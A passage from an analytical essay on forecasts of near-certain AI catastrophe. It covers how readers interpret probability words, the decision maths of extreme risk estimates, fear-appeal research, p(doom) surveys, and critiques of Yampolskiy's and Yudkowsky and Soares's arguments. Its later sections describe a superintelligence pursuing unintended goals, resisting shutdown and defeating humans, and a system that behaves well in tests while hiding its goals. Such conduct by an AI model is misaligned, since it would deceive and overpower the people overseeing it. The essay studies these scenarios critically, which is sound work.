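A table of definitions elsewhere is a poor substitute. In the 2012 study, agreement was 19% with a table and 21% with words alone. In the NATO study, by Mandel and Irwin, participants had just seen the definitions and could look at them again, but the median reading in the group given words alone was still close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". About 11% of this group answered 50% with almost no range around it, which suggests that some readers don't turn such phrases into numbers at all.

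Even when readers could see the official numerical range, between 18% and 70% of their best estimates fell outside it, depending on the study. Some of this misreading comes from how the range is written. According to Wintle and colleagues, other researchers found that people read "likely" as less extreme when it was defined as "> 66%" than when it was defined as "66–100%". Forecasters giving a range near 100% should therefore write "99–100%" rather than "> 99%".

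The evidence supports giving a number alone more than it supports combining it with words. In the NATO study, numbers alone did as well as words and numbers together (69% for both). Mandel and Irwin also cite a study of cancer treatment in which people overestimated the risks far more when a word such as "common" accompanied "up to 1 in 10" than when the number appeared alone. They warn that readers may mistake a phrase's definition for the forecaster's own uncertainty. If an analyst writes "almost certainly (95–99%)", the reader can't tell whether the range is the analyst's own, or whether the analyst believes 98% and has copied the range from ICD 203.

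Budescu and colleagues still favour using both words and numbers, because readers differ in which they prefer. They suggest fitting the range to each forecast instead of always printing the official one. In their study, volunteers who saw five-point ranges for "very likely" gave ranges of their own that were about half as wide as those given by volunteers who saw the official range (11 points against 23).

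Context can distort how people read numbers too. In a 1999 experiment, Paul Windschitl and Elke Weber told people that a traveller to either Calcutta or Honolulu had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. The Calcutta group described the chance in stronger words and later remembered it as a higher number. Ho and colleagues add that people can take a single figure to mean "exactly", "about", "at least" or "at most". These readings can differ greatly near certainty, because "at least 99%" includes 99.999999%.

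Analysts who dislike putting numbers on their judgments can get used to it. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that for eight years put a score out of ten beside each probability phrase, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". The analysts resisted at first, but the head of the trial reported that they adapted and that the scores drew more attention to their judgments. Scores out of ten are too coarse for near-certain forecasts, though, because 99% rounds to 10/10.

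Such a forecast should always give the number and the chance left over in the same sentence as the phrase, as in "almost certain (99%, so 1 chance in 100 that it doesn't happen)". The 2009, 2014, 2019 and 2021 studies didn't test numbers beside "almost certain" or "virtually certain", so the size of the benefit there is uncertain. But without the number, a reader can't tell whether the speaker means 99% or 99.999999%.

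## How warnings of near-certain catastrophe affect decisions, motivation and trust

An audience that knows exactly what a speaker means by 99% still has to decide how to respond. The arithmetic of that decision is fairly simple, but people often don't follow it.

### What one percentage point is worth

Cutting the risk of human extinction from 99% to 98% saves as many lives on average as cutting it from 2% to 1%. Either cut saves about 80 million expected lives, which is 1% of the roughly 8 billion people alive. A government that cares only about expected lives should pay the same for either.

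Zeckhauser and Sunstein, an economist and a legal scholar, discuss an example in which someone has to play Russian roulette but can pay to remove one bullet from a six-chambered gun. Most people would pay substantially more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although removing a bullet cuts the chance of death by one in six in both cases. If anything, they should pay more in the second case, since money is worth less to someone who will probably die.

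A percentage point may be much harder to gain near 100%, however. Suppose a research programme would double the odds of survival, whatever they are now:

| Chance of catastrophe before | Chance after | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 1.3 billion |
| 99% | 98.02% | 78 million |
| 99.99% | 99.98% | 800,000 |
| 99.999999% | 99.999998% | 80 |

Someone who really believed the risk was 99.999999% would expect this programme to save 80 lives, and could probably do more good by improving road safety. The extra nines matter much less for an action that would remove most of the risk. An enforced halt to AI development that cut the risk to 5% would save about 7.5 billion expected lives if the risk started at 99%, and 7.6 billion if it started at 99.999999%.

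### Desperate gambles

Now suppose the only alternative to the present course is a drastic one with a 30% risk of catastrophe. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad and nothing else is at stake, the right choice is the course with the lower risk. Someone who puts the present risk at 50% should switch, and so should someone who puts it at 99.99%, although their odds differ by a factor of about 10,000. Someone who puts it at 10% should stay with the present course.

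This choice therefore depends on whether the risk is 10% or 50%, but not on whether it is 99% or 99.99%. Even people campaigning for a halt don't need a probability that high to make their case. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the field of AI, and calls 99.999% certainty "an insane degree of confidence".

The difference between 99% and 99.99% matters when the alternative is also nearly hopeless. If the risk of catastrophe is 99%, it makes sense to accept an alternative with a 98% risk, and if it is 99.99%, one with a 99.9% risk. With an estimate that close to 100%, almost anything that might work seems worth trying, so a wrong estimate is dangerous. If the present risk is really 10%, someone who believes it is 99% and accepts an alternative with a 30% risk triples the danger and adds 1.6 billion expected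 deaths.

In his 2023 article in TIME, Yudkowsky wrote that nuclear-armed countries should be willing to run some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large AI training runs. If the probability of an AI catastrophe is 99%, that's easy to defend, provided the policy would work. At 2%, it depends on how much nuclear risk the policy would add. A company that is 99% sure a careless rival will destroy the world could use the same arithmetic to justify building superintelligence first, even if its own attempt had a 30% chance of destroying the world. If several companies reason this way about each other, each one's attempt gives the others more reason to be afraid.

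A near-certain estimate also makes it seem pointless to check before acting. Suppose an official hears 99% from one adviser and 10% from another, and trusts them equally. The average is 54.5%, so the official should prefer the 30% gamble to the present course. But suppose a six-month study would show which adviser is right. The official could then gamble only if the pessimist is right, and the overall risk would be

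$$0.5 \times 30\% + 0.5 \times 10\% = 20\%$$

The study cuts the risk by ten percentage points, so it's worth waiting for unless the delay adds more than that. An official who starts 99% sure that the pessimist is right would expect the study to cut the risk by only 0.2 points, and would probably skip it. Skipping it does less harm if the drastic step can be reversed. Governments can lift a halt on AI research after a year if the warning turns out to be wrong, but they can't undo a nuclear war.

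### Fear and the size of the risk

All of this assumes that people pay attention to the probability. When the outcome is frightening enough, they may not. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that involved some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", and to state how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people imagined a $20 penalty instead. The median answers were:

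| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

Raising the probability from 1% to 99% multiplied the price people would pay to avoid the penalty by 18, but the price to avoid the shock by only 1.4, an increase of $3. Zeckhauser and Sunstein add that the median price for avoiding a certain shock was $19.86, so the last percentage point added almost $10. This fits the certainty effect, though the payments were small and hypothetical.

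In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) asked Harvard law students how much money they would want for accepting a chance of a shock. Students who named a low enough price could get the money and face that chance. For a shock right after class, the median price was $50 whether the chance was 1% or 100%. But only 23 students priced the 1% chance and 12 the certain shock, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

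They also asked 67 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. With a plain description, the median was $100 for a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $25 for a risk of 1 in a million. When the description added that the cancer "eats away at the internal organs", the median was $100 for the larger risk and $200 for the smaller one. This reversal could be due to chance, but the students clearly didn't offer more to remove the larger risk.

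Another experiment from the 2001 paper did not replicate. Forty people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When they had only a 1% chance of getting what they chose, 70% preferred the kiss, compared with 35% when they were sure to get it. Rottenstreich and Hsee argued that people are less sensitive to probability when an outcome stirs strong feelings. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 7,218 people, 47% preferred the kiss at a 1% chance and 51% when it was certain, a small difference in the opposite direction. The repeat didn't involve shocks, but it weakens the theory behind both experiments.

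Anger may have a similar effect to fear. In a 1998 study that Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe, people reacted to nuclear waste in the same way whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million, but reacted differently to the two risks when the danger was radon, a natural gas that seeps into basements. Outrage about the waste affected people's reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. People who think companies are imposing AI on them may react to it more as they do to nuclear waste than to radon.

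Nearly all of this research is about people overreacting to small risks. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, suggest in a footnote that people would respond too little to a cut in a very high risk, because they think "I'm sure it's going to happen anyway". That would explain why someone might care little about a cut from 99% to 98%, but the paper includes no experiment that tests it.

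### Alarm without anything to do

Research on fear appeals comes closer to testing whether frightening people leads them to act. These messages describe a serious threat and recommend a way to reduce it, such as a photograph of a diseased lung with a number to call for help with quitting smoking. According to one widely used theory, the Extended Parallel Process Model, the response depends on whether people think that the recommended action would work and that they could do it. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) summarises the two outcomes the theory predicts. People who feel able to act try to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. People who feel threatened but helpless try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the message, rejecting it or playing down the threat.

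Whether fear appeals work has been disputed for decades. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (2021), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, which campaigns against drug abuse, considers them ineffective. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have not settled the dispute. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined studies of more than 27,000 people and found a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, which was larger when the message also told people what they could do. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) were much more selective, including only experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it, and that measured behaviour. In those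 experiments, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act.

The two analyses differ on whether fear does any good by itself, but in both, it worked better alongside something people can do. Tannenbaum's result also counts against the idea that frightening messages usually make people give up. But few health messages tell people that they're almost certain to die whatever they do.

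The evidence is weakest on what people do after a warning. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a 2024 review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of road-safety experiments, found that the messages frightened people a great deal but had no significant effect on how they drove.

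Warnings about AI face a further difficulty because nobody can protect themselves alone from human extinction, whereas a vaccine takes a few minutes and protects the person who gets it. When a former AI company researcher's warning spread widely in September 2026, Forlini (2026) objected in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that it was more likely to create anxiety than change, because it gave the public nothing specific to act on. This is a journalist's opinion, but it is what the theory would predict.

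Forecasting near-certain catastrophe can also undermine a call to prevent it. An overall forecast of 99.999999% already accounts for everything people might do, so it implies that their efforts will almost surely fail. Separate forecasts for a world with a halt and a world without one avoid this problem because they describe both the threat and a way to reduce it, just as a doctor can tell a smoker both that smoking is deadly and that quitting works.

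### Experiments on warnings about AI

Some critics fear that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions, misinformation and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. Participants then rated different effects of AI.

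The headlines about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. In the first, people rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms after reading about existential threats. Participants considered present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

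This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about other problems. It's weaker evidence about newspapers and governments, because a participant can raise one rating without lowering another, while a minister who spends more time on superintelligence has less time for biased hiring software.

Hoes and Gilardi used headlines, while *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured the effect of about an hour of argument. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them estimated, both before and after the event, the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe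 and permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer afterwards, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change. The biggest shift was among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, of whom 9 gave a higher answer and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none gave a higher answer and two gave a lower one. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

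That last result counts against widespread fatalism, since people who had given up would have less reason to call the problem a priority, though people can think something should be a priority and still expect every attempt to fail. Kestin and Soares had no control group, and they didn't ask whether anyone in the audience felt helpless or follow up on what people did next. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the speaker co-wrote the study. People may also have felt some pressure to give higher answers after the talk, even anonymously.

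Neither study compared different probabilities, so neither can show whether hearing "99%" makes people less willing to act than hearing "20%". No one seems to have tested this directly yet. The nearest evidence is the voting game described earlier, in which fewer people paid to vote when a forecast gave one side a high chance of winning. A better test would give people the same warning about AI with a probability of 20%, 99% or 99.999999%. Half of each group would also get a specific request, such as writing to a legislator, and researchers would count the letters sent. Until someone runs such a test, claims that high numbers cause fatalism or spur people to act are guesses.

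### Trust after a failed forecast

If the deadline passes and nothing happens, how much the audience trusts the forecaster next time should depend heavily on the probability the forecaster gave. Suppose a pessimist forecasts a catastrophe by 2035 and a rival puts the chance at 50%. Survival was five times as probable on the rival's view if the pessimist said 90% (50% against 10%), and 5,000 times as probable if the pessimist said 99.99% (50% against 0.01%). The table shows how survival changes the confidence of a reader who had been 90% sure that the pessimist's number, and not the rival's, was right.

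| Pessimist's forecast | Likelihood ratio for the rival after survival | Reader's new confidence in the pessimist's number |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 64% |
| 99% | 50 | 15% |
| 99.99% | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 99.999999% | 50 million | 0.00002% |

If a catastrophe forecast at 90% doesn't happen, a reader who trusted the forecast should still think 90% was probably right, because such forecasts are supposed to fail one time in ten. But the reader should almost completely reject the number if the forecast was 99.99%. The forecaster's reasons may still have some value, since they could have been good reasons for saying 80%.

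A distant deadline makes the test much slower. If the 99.99% covers a century and the yearly risk is constant, that risk is about 9%, compared with 0.7% for the rival's 50%. One quiet year is then only 1.09 times as probable on the rival's view as on the pessimist's, and ten quiet years are 2.3 times as probable. Someone who mocks the pessimist after a quiet decade has only weak evidence. If the danger starts only when somebody builds superintelligence, quiet years before then are hardly evidence about whether it would be deadly.

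People judge a failed forecast partly by how it was expressed, not by calculating likelihood ratios. In *When unlikely outcomes occur* (2019), Jenkins, Harris and Lark studied how a forecaster's credibility changes when an outcome they described as unlikely occurs. Forecasters lost the least credibility when they had used a number instead of words. Surviving after a forecast of a 99% chance of catastrophe is also an unlikely outcome, so using a number may help there too. But these experiments mostly concerned outcomes given a chance of around 20%, and people may be much less forgiving when the outcome was given only a 1% chance.

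Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that similar tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where false alarms were more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The most likely explanation is that people had lost trust in the warnings and learned to ignore them, although the places may have differed in other ways.

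LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, ran an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the false alarms made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast led them to follow the advice more often and make better decisions. People can learn over many icy nights how far to trust a forecast, but a forecast of extinction may have only one deadline. The result still suggests that forecasters can keep people's trust by admitting in advance how often their warnings will be wrong, and someone who gives a probability of 99.99% admits almost no chance of error.

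### Forecasts that nobody sees come true

Nobody can survive to see a forecast of human extinction come true, so the track record of such forecasts can contain only failures. Suppose forecasters on 100 planets each announce a 90% chance of extinction by a certain date. If they are right about the risk, about 90 planets die out, and people on the other ten remember a failed forecast. If the real risk is only 1%, people on about 99 planets remember one. In both cases, the survivors can truthfully say that every extinction forecast so far has been wrong, so that record can't show them whether the risk was low or they were lucky. Failed forecasts of famines and bank collapses are more informative, because people would have been around to see them come true.

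Surviving past the deadline is evidence about how high the risk was. On the 100 planets, about 10% of people would survive if the risk was 90%, and about 99% if it was 1%. Some people argue that survival is no evidence at all, since survivors couldn't have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie answered this with the story of a prisoner facing a firing squad of 50 marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose.

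Leslie's reply works less well for dangers that passed before anyone was born. The gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the collider argument involves such dangers, because nobody was alive during the Earth's first few billion years to see whether it would survive.

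## Reading the published estimates of AI catastrophe

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction against past outcomes, so readers of the published AI estimates have to rely on what each forecaster said and why. Yampolskiy's 99.999999% is a useful example because the original statement is so short that readers have to look elsewhere for almost everything about it.

### Where the eight nines come from

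On 12 March 2024 Yampolskiy wrote on X, "I am at 99.999999%", and linked to the *List of p(doom) values* from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI. The list defines p(doom) as the probability of "very bad outcomes" from AI, such as extinction, a takeover by AI or social collapse after a cyberattack. According to a note on the list, people use different definitions and often leave out the time horizon. So the post gave a probability for a vaguely defined event, with no deadline or condition.

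Reporters filled these gaps differently. TechRadar wrote that AI would wipe out humanity, while TweakTown's *AI safety expert predicts a 99.999999% chance of p(doom)* also counted enslavement or "a similar unthinkable scenario". TweakTown guessed that Yampolskiy wanted to raise serious concerns more than to predict certain doom. But he has kept defending estimates of about this size with arguments, so it's fairer to take the eight nines literally than as a figure of speech.

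In the 2024 interview, Lex Fridman supplied the hundred-year deadline, and Yampolskiy added the condition that somebody creates general superintelligence. *AI Risk Expert* (2026), a blog's summary of a podcast Yampolskiy recorded later, gives his estimate as a 99.99% chance of extinction following the creation of superintelligence. This estimate covers a narrower event than the 2024 post, and its odds are about 10,000 times lower, though the wording may be the blogger's. In an April interview with Triggernometry (2026), Yampolskiy urged developers to build narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. This advice makes sense only if people could still avoid the disaster by not building superintelligence.

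The best reconstruction is therefore "If anyone builds general superintelligence, something very bad will happen to humanity within about 100 years." This claim is much narrower than readers would assume from the number alone, but the estimate still allows only one chance in 100 million that it is wrong.

### Yudkowsky's figure

Lists of p(doom) values usually give Yudkowsky's as "above 95%", and a March 2023 round-up listed a guess of above 90%. The most exact figure attributed to him is 99.5%, from the opening of *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, a New York Times profile published on 12 September 2025. The reporter was recalling a remark from their first meeting and gave no date for it.

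The remark that AI was going to kill the reporter is more specific than most p(doom) statements. It would be true only if AI killed the reporter within their natural lifetime, so a future in which AI takes control but lets people live wouldn't count.

Otherwise Yudkowsky has mostly used words rather than numbers. In 2022, according to Lawfare, he wrote that survival "is unattainable". He also objects to the term p(doom). A LessWrong discussion, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, shows how hard it is to agree on a replacement. One suggestion was the probability of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques". A commenter objected that developers will be using different techniques by the time they build it, so this number could greatly overestimate the risk.

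### The other individual estimates

Most of the best-known estimates are much lower than these, and few are any more precise about what they cover.

| Who and when | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, March 2024 | 99.999999% | "very bad outcomes" | not stated | not stated |
| Yudkowsky, reported September 2025 | 99.5% | AI kills the reporter | the reporter's lifetime (implied) | not stated |
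| Geoffrey Irving, October 2026 | 50% | doom | not stated | if superintelligence is created |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | not stated | not stated |
| Hinton, June 2024 | 10–20% | AI catastrophe | not stated | not stated |
| Yann LeCun, April 2024 | below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | not stated | not stated |

Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Safety Institute, is the only one of the six to attach a condition to the number itself. Hubinger's "greater than 10%" is unusual because it has an explicit deadline of a decade.

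The event in a probability estimate can change as people repeat it. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated the chance of things going "really, really badly". A year later, the Forecasting Research Institute cited this as his estimate of the chance of human extinction within the next few decades. A permanent AI-assisted dictatorship would fit Amodei's words but not the Institute's version. Axios reports his estimate for a "catastrophic outcome" as 10% to 25%.

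Hinton has given two numbers for the risk, and they mean different things. His own impression was above 50%, and he arrived at 10–20% after taking other people's views into account. He calls even the lower number a gut feeling. LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, also thinks any such number is a wild guess, but he told Axios that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

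### What groups of forecasters say

Surveys usually define the event and the deadline, so their estimates are easier to compare. The table gives medians unless otherwise noted, and "mass death" means that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Group | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | mass death / extinction | 2100 | 12% / 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | mass death / extinction | 2100 | 2.1% / 0.38% |
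| 2,778 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years | 5% (mean 14.4%) |
| 59 AI safety and existential-risk leaders, February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% (mean 34%) |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | mass death | 2100 | 5% |
| Four AI models (AIRO), September 2026 | mass death | 2100 | 12.3% |

Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* takes the tournament figures from The Economist. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because AI has since progressed faster than either group expected.

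The 2026 panel is more useful because its organisers also asked for conditional forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put AI-caused mass death by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity had died.

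The rapid scenario is the closest match in these surveys to Yampolskiy's condition, but his odds are about 900 million times higher than the panel's. Some of the gap comes from the event, since his can include futures in which few people die. The conditions may also differ, because AI that surpasses the best people may still fall short of superintelligence. Neither difference could account for a gap this large, so the panel and Yampolskiy also disagree about what very powerful AI would do.

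AIRO's models put the probability of mass death at 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, higher than the panel's 0.3% and 2%. But the individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so choosing a different four models could easily change the median.

Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study from late 2025, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the following five years. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody takes further action. A catastrophe here could be a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses or, as the University of Queensland (2026) explains, a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Humanity would survive all of these, so the finding is much further from Yudkowsky's view than a headline could make it sound.

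Experts' estimates differ even when the threshold for catastrophe is low. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. The 2026 panel gave at most a 25% chance that a single AI-driven event would kill 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2031. The 18 risks surely overlap, and the first study may have counted losses that build up gradually. People also seem to give higher totals when asked about many dangers one at a time.

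### Who gets asked

The 25% from February 2026 and the 5% from the expert panel come from very different people. The 25% comes from the 59 leaders, who were attending a summit on existential risk. Few people who put that risk at 0.1% would make a career of reducing it, and the organisers wouldn't have had much reason to invite them. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nine people gave 70% or more. Even in a group selected for taking the danger seriously, nobody gave a probability as high as 99%. The highest answer was 95%.

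The event also raised their estimates. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Respondents disagreed about whether handing the world to AI successors with human values would count.

The panel's experts have a different background. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) describes an earlier round with 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. They know a lot about how technology spreads and how governments respond to it. But less than a quarter were computer scientists, and many may never have studied the arguments about controlling superintelligence. Whether that hurts their judgment or protects it depends on how good those arguments are.

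Organisers can also produce a gap between estimates on purpose. For *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for their opposing views. The worried group, all subject-matter experts, put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. An average of these estimates would mostly reflect how many people the organisers invited from each side.

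#### Loyalty and comfort

People may also raise or lower their numbers to fit in. Someone who works on AI safety may give a high p(doom) to show that they take the problem seriously, while someone in an AI company or a university department where colleagues laugh at talk of catastrophe may give a low one to show good sense.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers is unusually open about why he might prefer a low estimate. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he writes that part of him had resisted studying the subject because it might leave him with moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. If he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he would have to ask himself whether he could face his grandson without making a big effort to prevent it. He adds that 30% isn't an extreme estimate in some circles. Someone who had spent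 years in those circles might be just as uncomfortable giving an estimate of 3%.

Groups can also limit how high an estimate can go and still sound reasonable. The background material for the 2022 tournament mentioned two prominent estimates of about 10%. A participant who put the probability of AI extinction at 22% suspected that others had treated 10% as the pessimists' estimate and hadn't wanted to look even crazier by going higher.

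Hinton lowered his estimate from above 50% to 10–20% to account for other people's opinions. This is defensible, since those opinions are evidence, but it causes problems when readers combine estimates from several people. If ten researchers have each moved towards the average of the other nine, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent judgments.

Nobody knows how much loyalty shifts a speaker's estimate, so a reader can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. It's better to ask how surprising the number is coming from that speaker. If someone would have said 90% whatever the evidence was, their saying it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's estimate. The speaker's arguments may still be good, and a reader can assess those directly.

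### The case that nobody can control superintelligence

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine". He thinks permanent safety is impossible, just as a perpetual motion machine is.

He argues that developers can't make the system safe once and stop, because it will keep learning, change itself and meet people who want to misuse it. They have to defend against every possible failure, while an attacker needs to find only one. They also can't list the failures in advance, because they can't predict what a smarter system will do. Squirrels planning to kill humans, he says, would never think of the methods available to us. A mistake may also be final, because humanity can't recover from extinction the way a bank customer can get a new card after a hack.

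As evidence, he said in 2024 that people had managed to push every large language model he knew of into doing something its developers didn't intend. These failures did limited damage because the systems had limited abilities. He thinks a system that could affect all of humanity would do proportionally more damage.

Some simple arithmetic shows how this could lead to an enormous number. Suppose a superintelligence meets many situations in which control might fail fatally, and each has an independent 1% chance of ending that way. After about 1,830 such situations, the chance that humanity is still safe is

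$$0.99^{1830} \approx 0.00000001$$

which is the one in 100 million that Yampolskiy leaves. On these assumptions, eight nines isn't a wild exaggeration. It's what happens when a small risk never goes away.

#### Where the comparison breaks down

Physicists rule out perpetual motion because it would break laws of thermodynamics that have survived an immense number of tests. No comparable law rules out controlling AI. Computer scientists have proved that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever do some particular thing. But engineers only need to check the program they are building, and they can choose a design that is easier to check.

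The 1,830 situations aren't independent either, since a control method that really worked would work in nearly all of them. Even a 5% chance of finding such a method would limit the estimate to about 95%.

Yampolskiy's standard of "zero bugs" for a century may also be too strict. Fridman objected that there is a big leap from a system doing something unintended to its killing billions of people. Yampolskiy answered that damage grows with capability, but this doesn't establish how often failures would be that severe. For example, a lorry driver's mistakes can kill people, but most of those mistakes don't.

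He also concedes that people can "keep up for a while" but not indefinitely. This makes it much easier to defend the claim that catastrophe will happen eventually than the claim that it will almost certainly happen by 2124. If control holds for the first 50 years, reaching 99.999999% within 100 years takes a yearly risk of about 31% from then on, instead of 17% throughout.

These replies don't show that anyone knows how to control a superintelligence. Yampolskiy could be right that every method developers have proposed would fail, and that would justify a high estimate. It wouldn't justify 99.999999%, which also requires being almost certain that methods nobody has thought of yet would fail.

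### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies less on the claim that safe superintelligence is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people might one day learn to build it, but think that today's developers are nowhere near being able to.

The argument for near-certain catastrophe begins with how companies make AI. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can determine the system's goals by inspecting the result. Training for success at hard tasks tends to produce systems that pursue goals persistently and work around obstacles, but those goals may not be the ones the trainers intended. Evolution, for example, selected human ancestors for passing on their genes, and produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception.

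A superintelligence with its own goals would have reason to act against people even if it didn't hate them, because they would be using energy and materials it had other uses for, and might try to switch it off or build a rival. It would win because it would be better than they are at planning, persuasion and technology. Developers have to make it safe the first time, because methods tested on AI too weak to take over may fail on AI that is strong enough.

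This explains why Yudkowsky and Soares think survival is so unlikely without a halt, but not why improvements in safety research don't make them more optimistic. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an online explainer, describes Yudkowsky's view that humanity is at the bad end of a "logistic success curve". A logistic curve is S-shaped and almost flat at the bottom, so if humanity is doing badly in several ways at once, fixing one of them barely changes the chance of survival.

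The curve is another way of drawing log odds. Suppose each major improvement multiplies the odds of survival by ten:

| Starting estimate of doom | Survival now | After one improvement | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 4.8% | 33% | 83% |
| 99.999999% | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 |

Yudkowsky's 99.5% and Yampolskiy's figure look similar in a list, but three improvements would make survival likely under Yudkowsky's estimate and would barely raise the chance of survival under Yampolskiy's.

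#### The replies

The most common objection is that AI doesn't want anything. Gowers raised it with Yudkowsky in a conversation they recorded in January 2025. Gowers now calls his own arguments from that time "layer 1", meaning that they come to mind first and already have well-known answers. The answer to this objection is that a chess program can play as if it wants to win without having feelings. Gowers found the book better than he had expected, but he is still too uncertain to argue for any particular level of risk.

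The comparison with evolution is more open to criticism. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a LessWrong essay, accepts it as an aid to intuition but says the book mostly ignores the differences between evolution and AI training. Evolution had no plan and couldn't inspect a brain, whereas developers can choose the training data, test for bad behaviour and train again. A commenter on the essay suggested that Yudkowsky and Soares had put their answers in the book's online appendices. One obvious answer is that a capable system might behave well in tests while keeping goals that the tests don't reveal. That is a serious possibility, but supporting it requires evidence about AI, which the comparison with evolution can't provide.

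Another reply is that the book's claim may stop applying as AI development changes. The claim covers AI built with anything like current techniques and understanding, but techniques are changing quickly, and developers may learn a lot from weaker systems that misbehave. Some of the 2026 panel's forecasters expected early disasters to force governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the first system able to defeat humanity might give no such warning.

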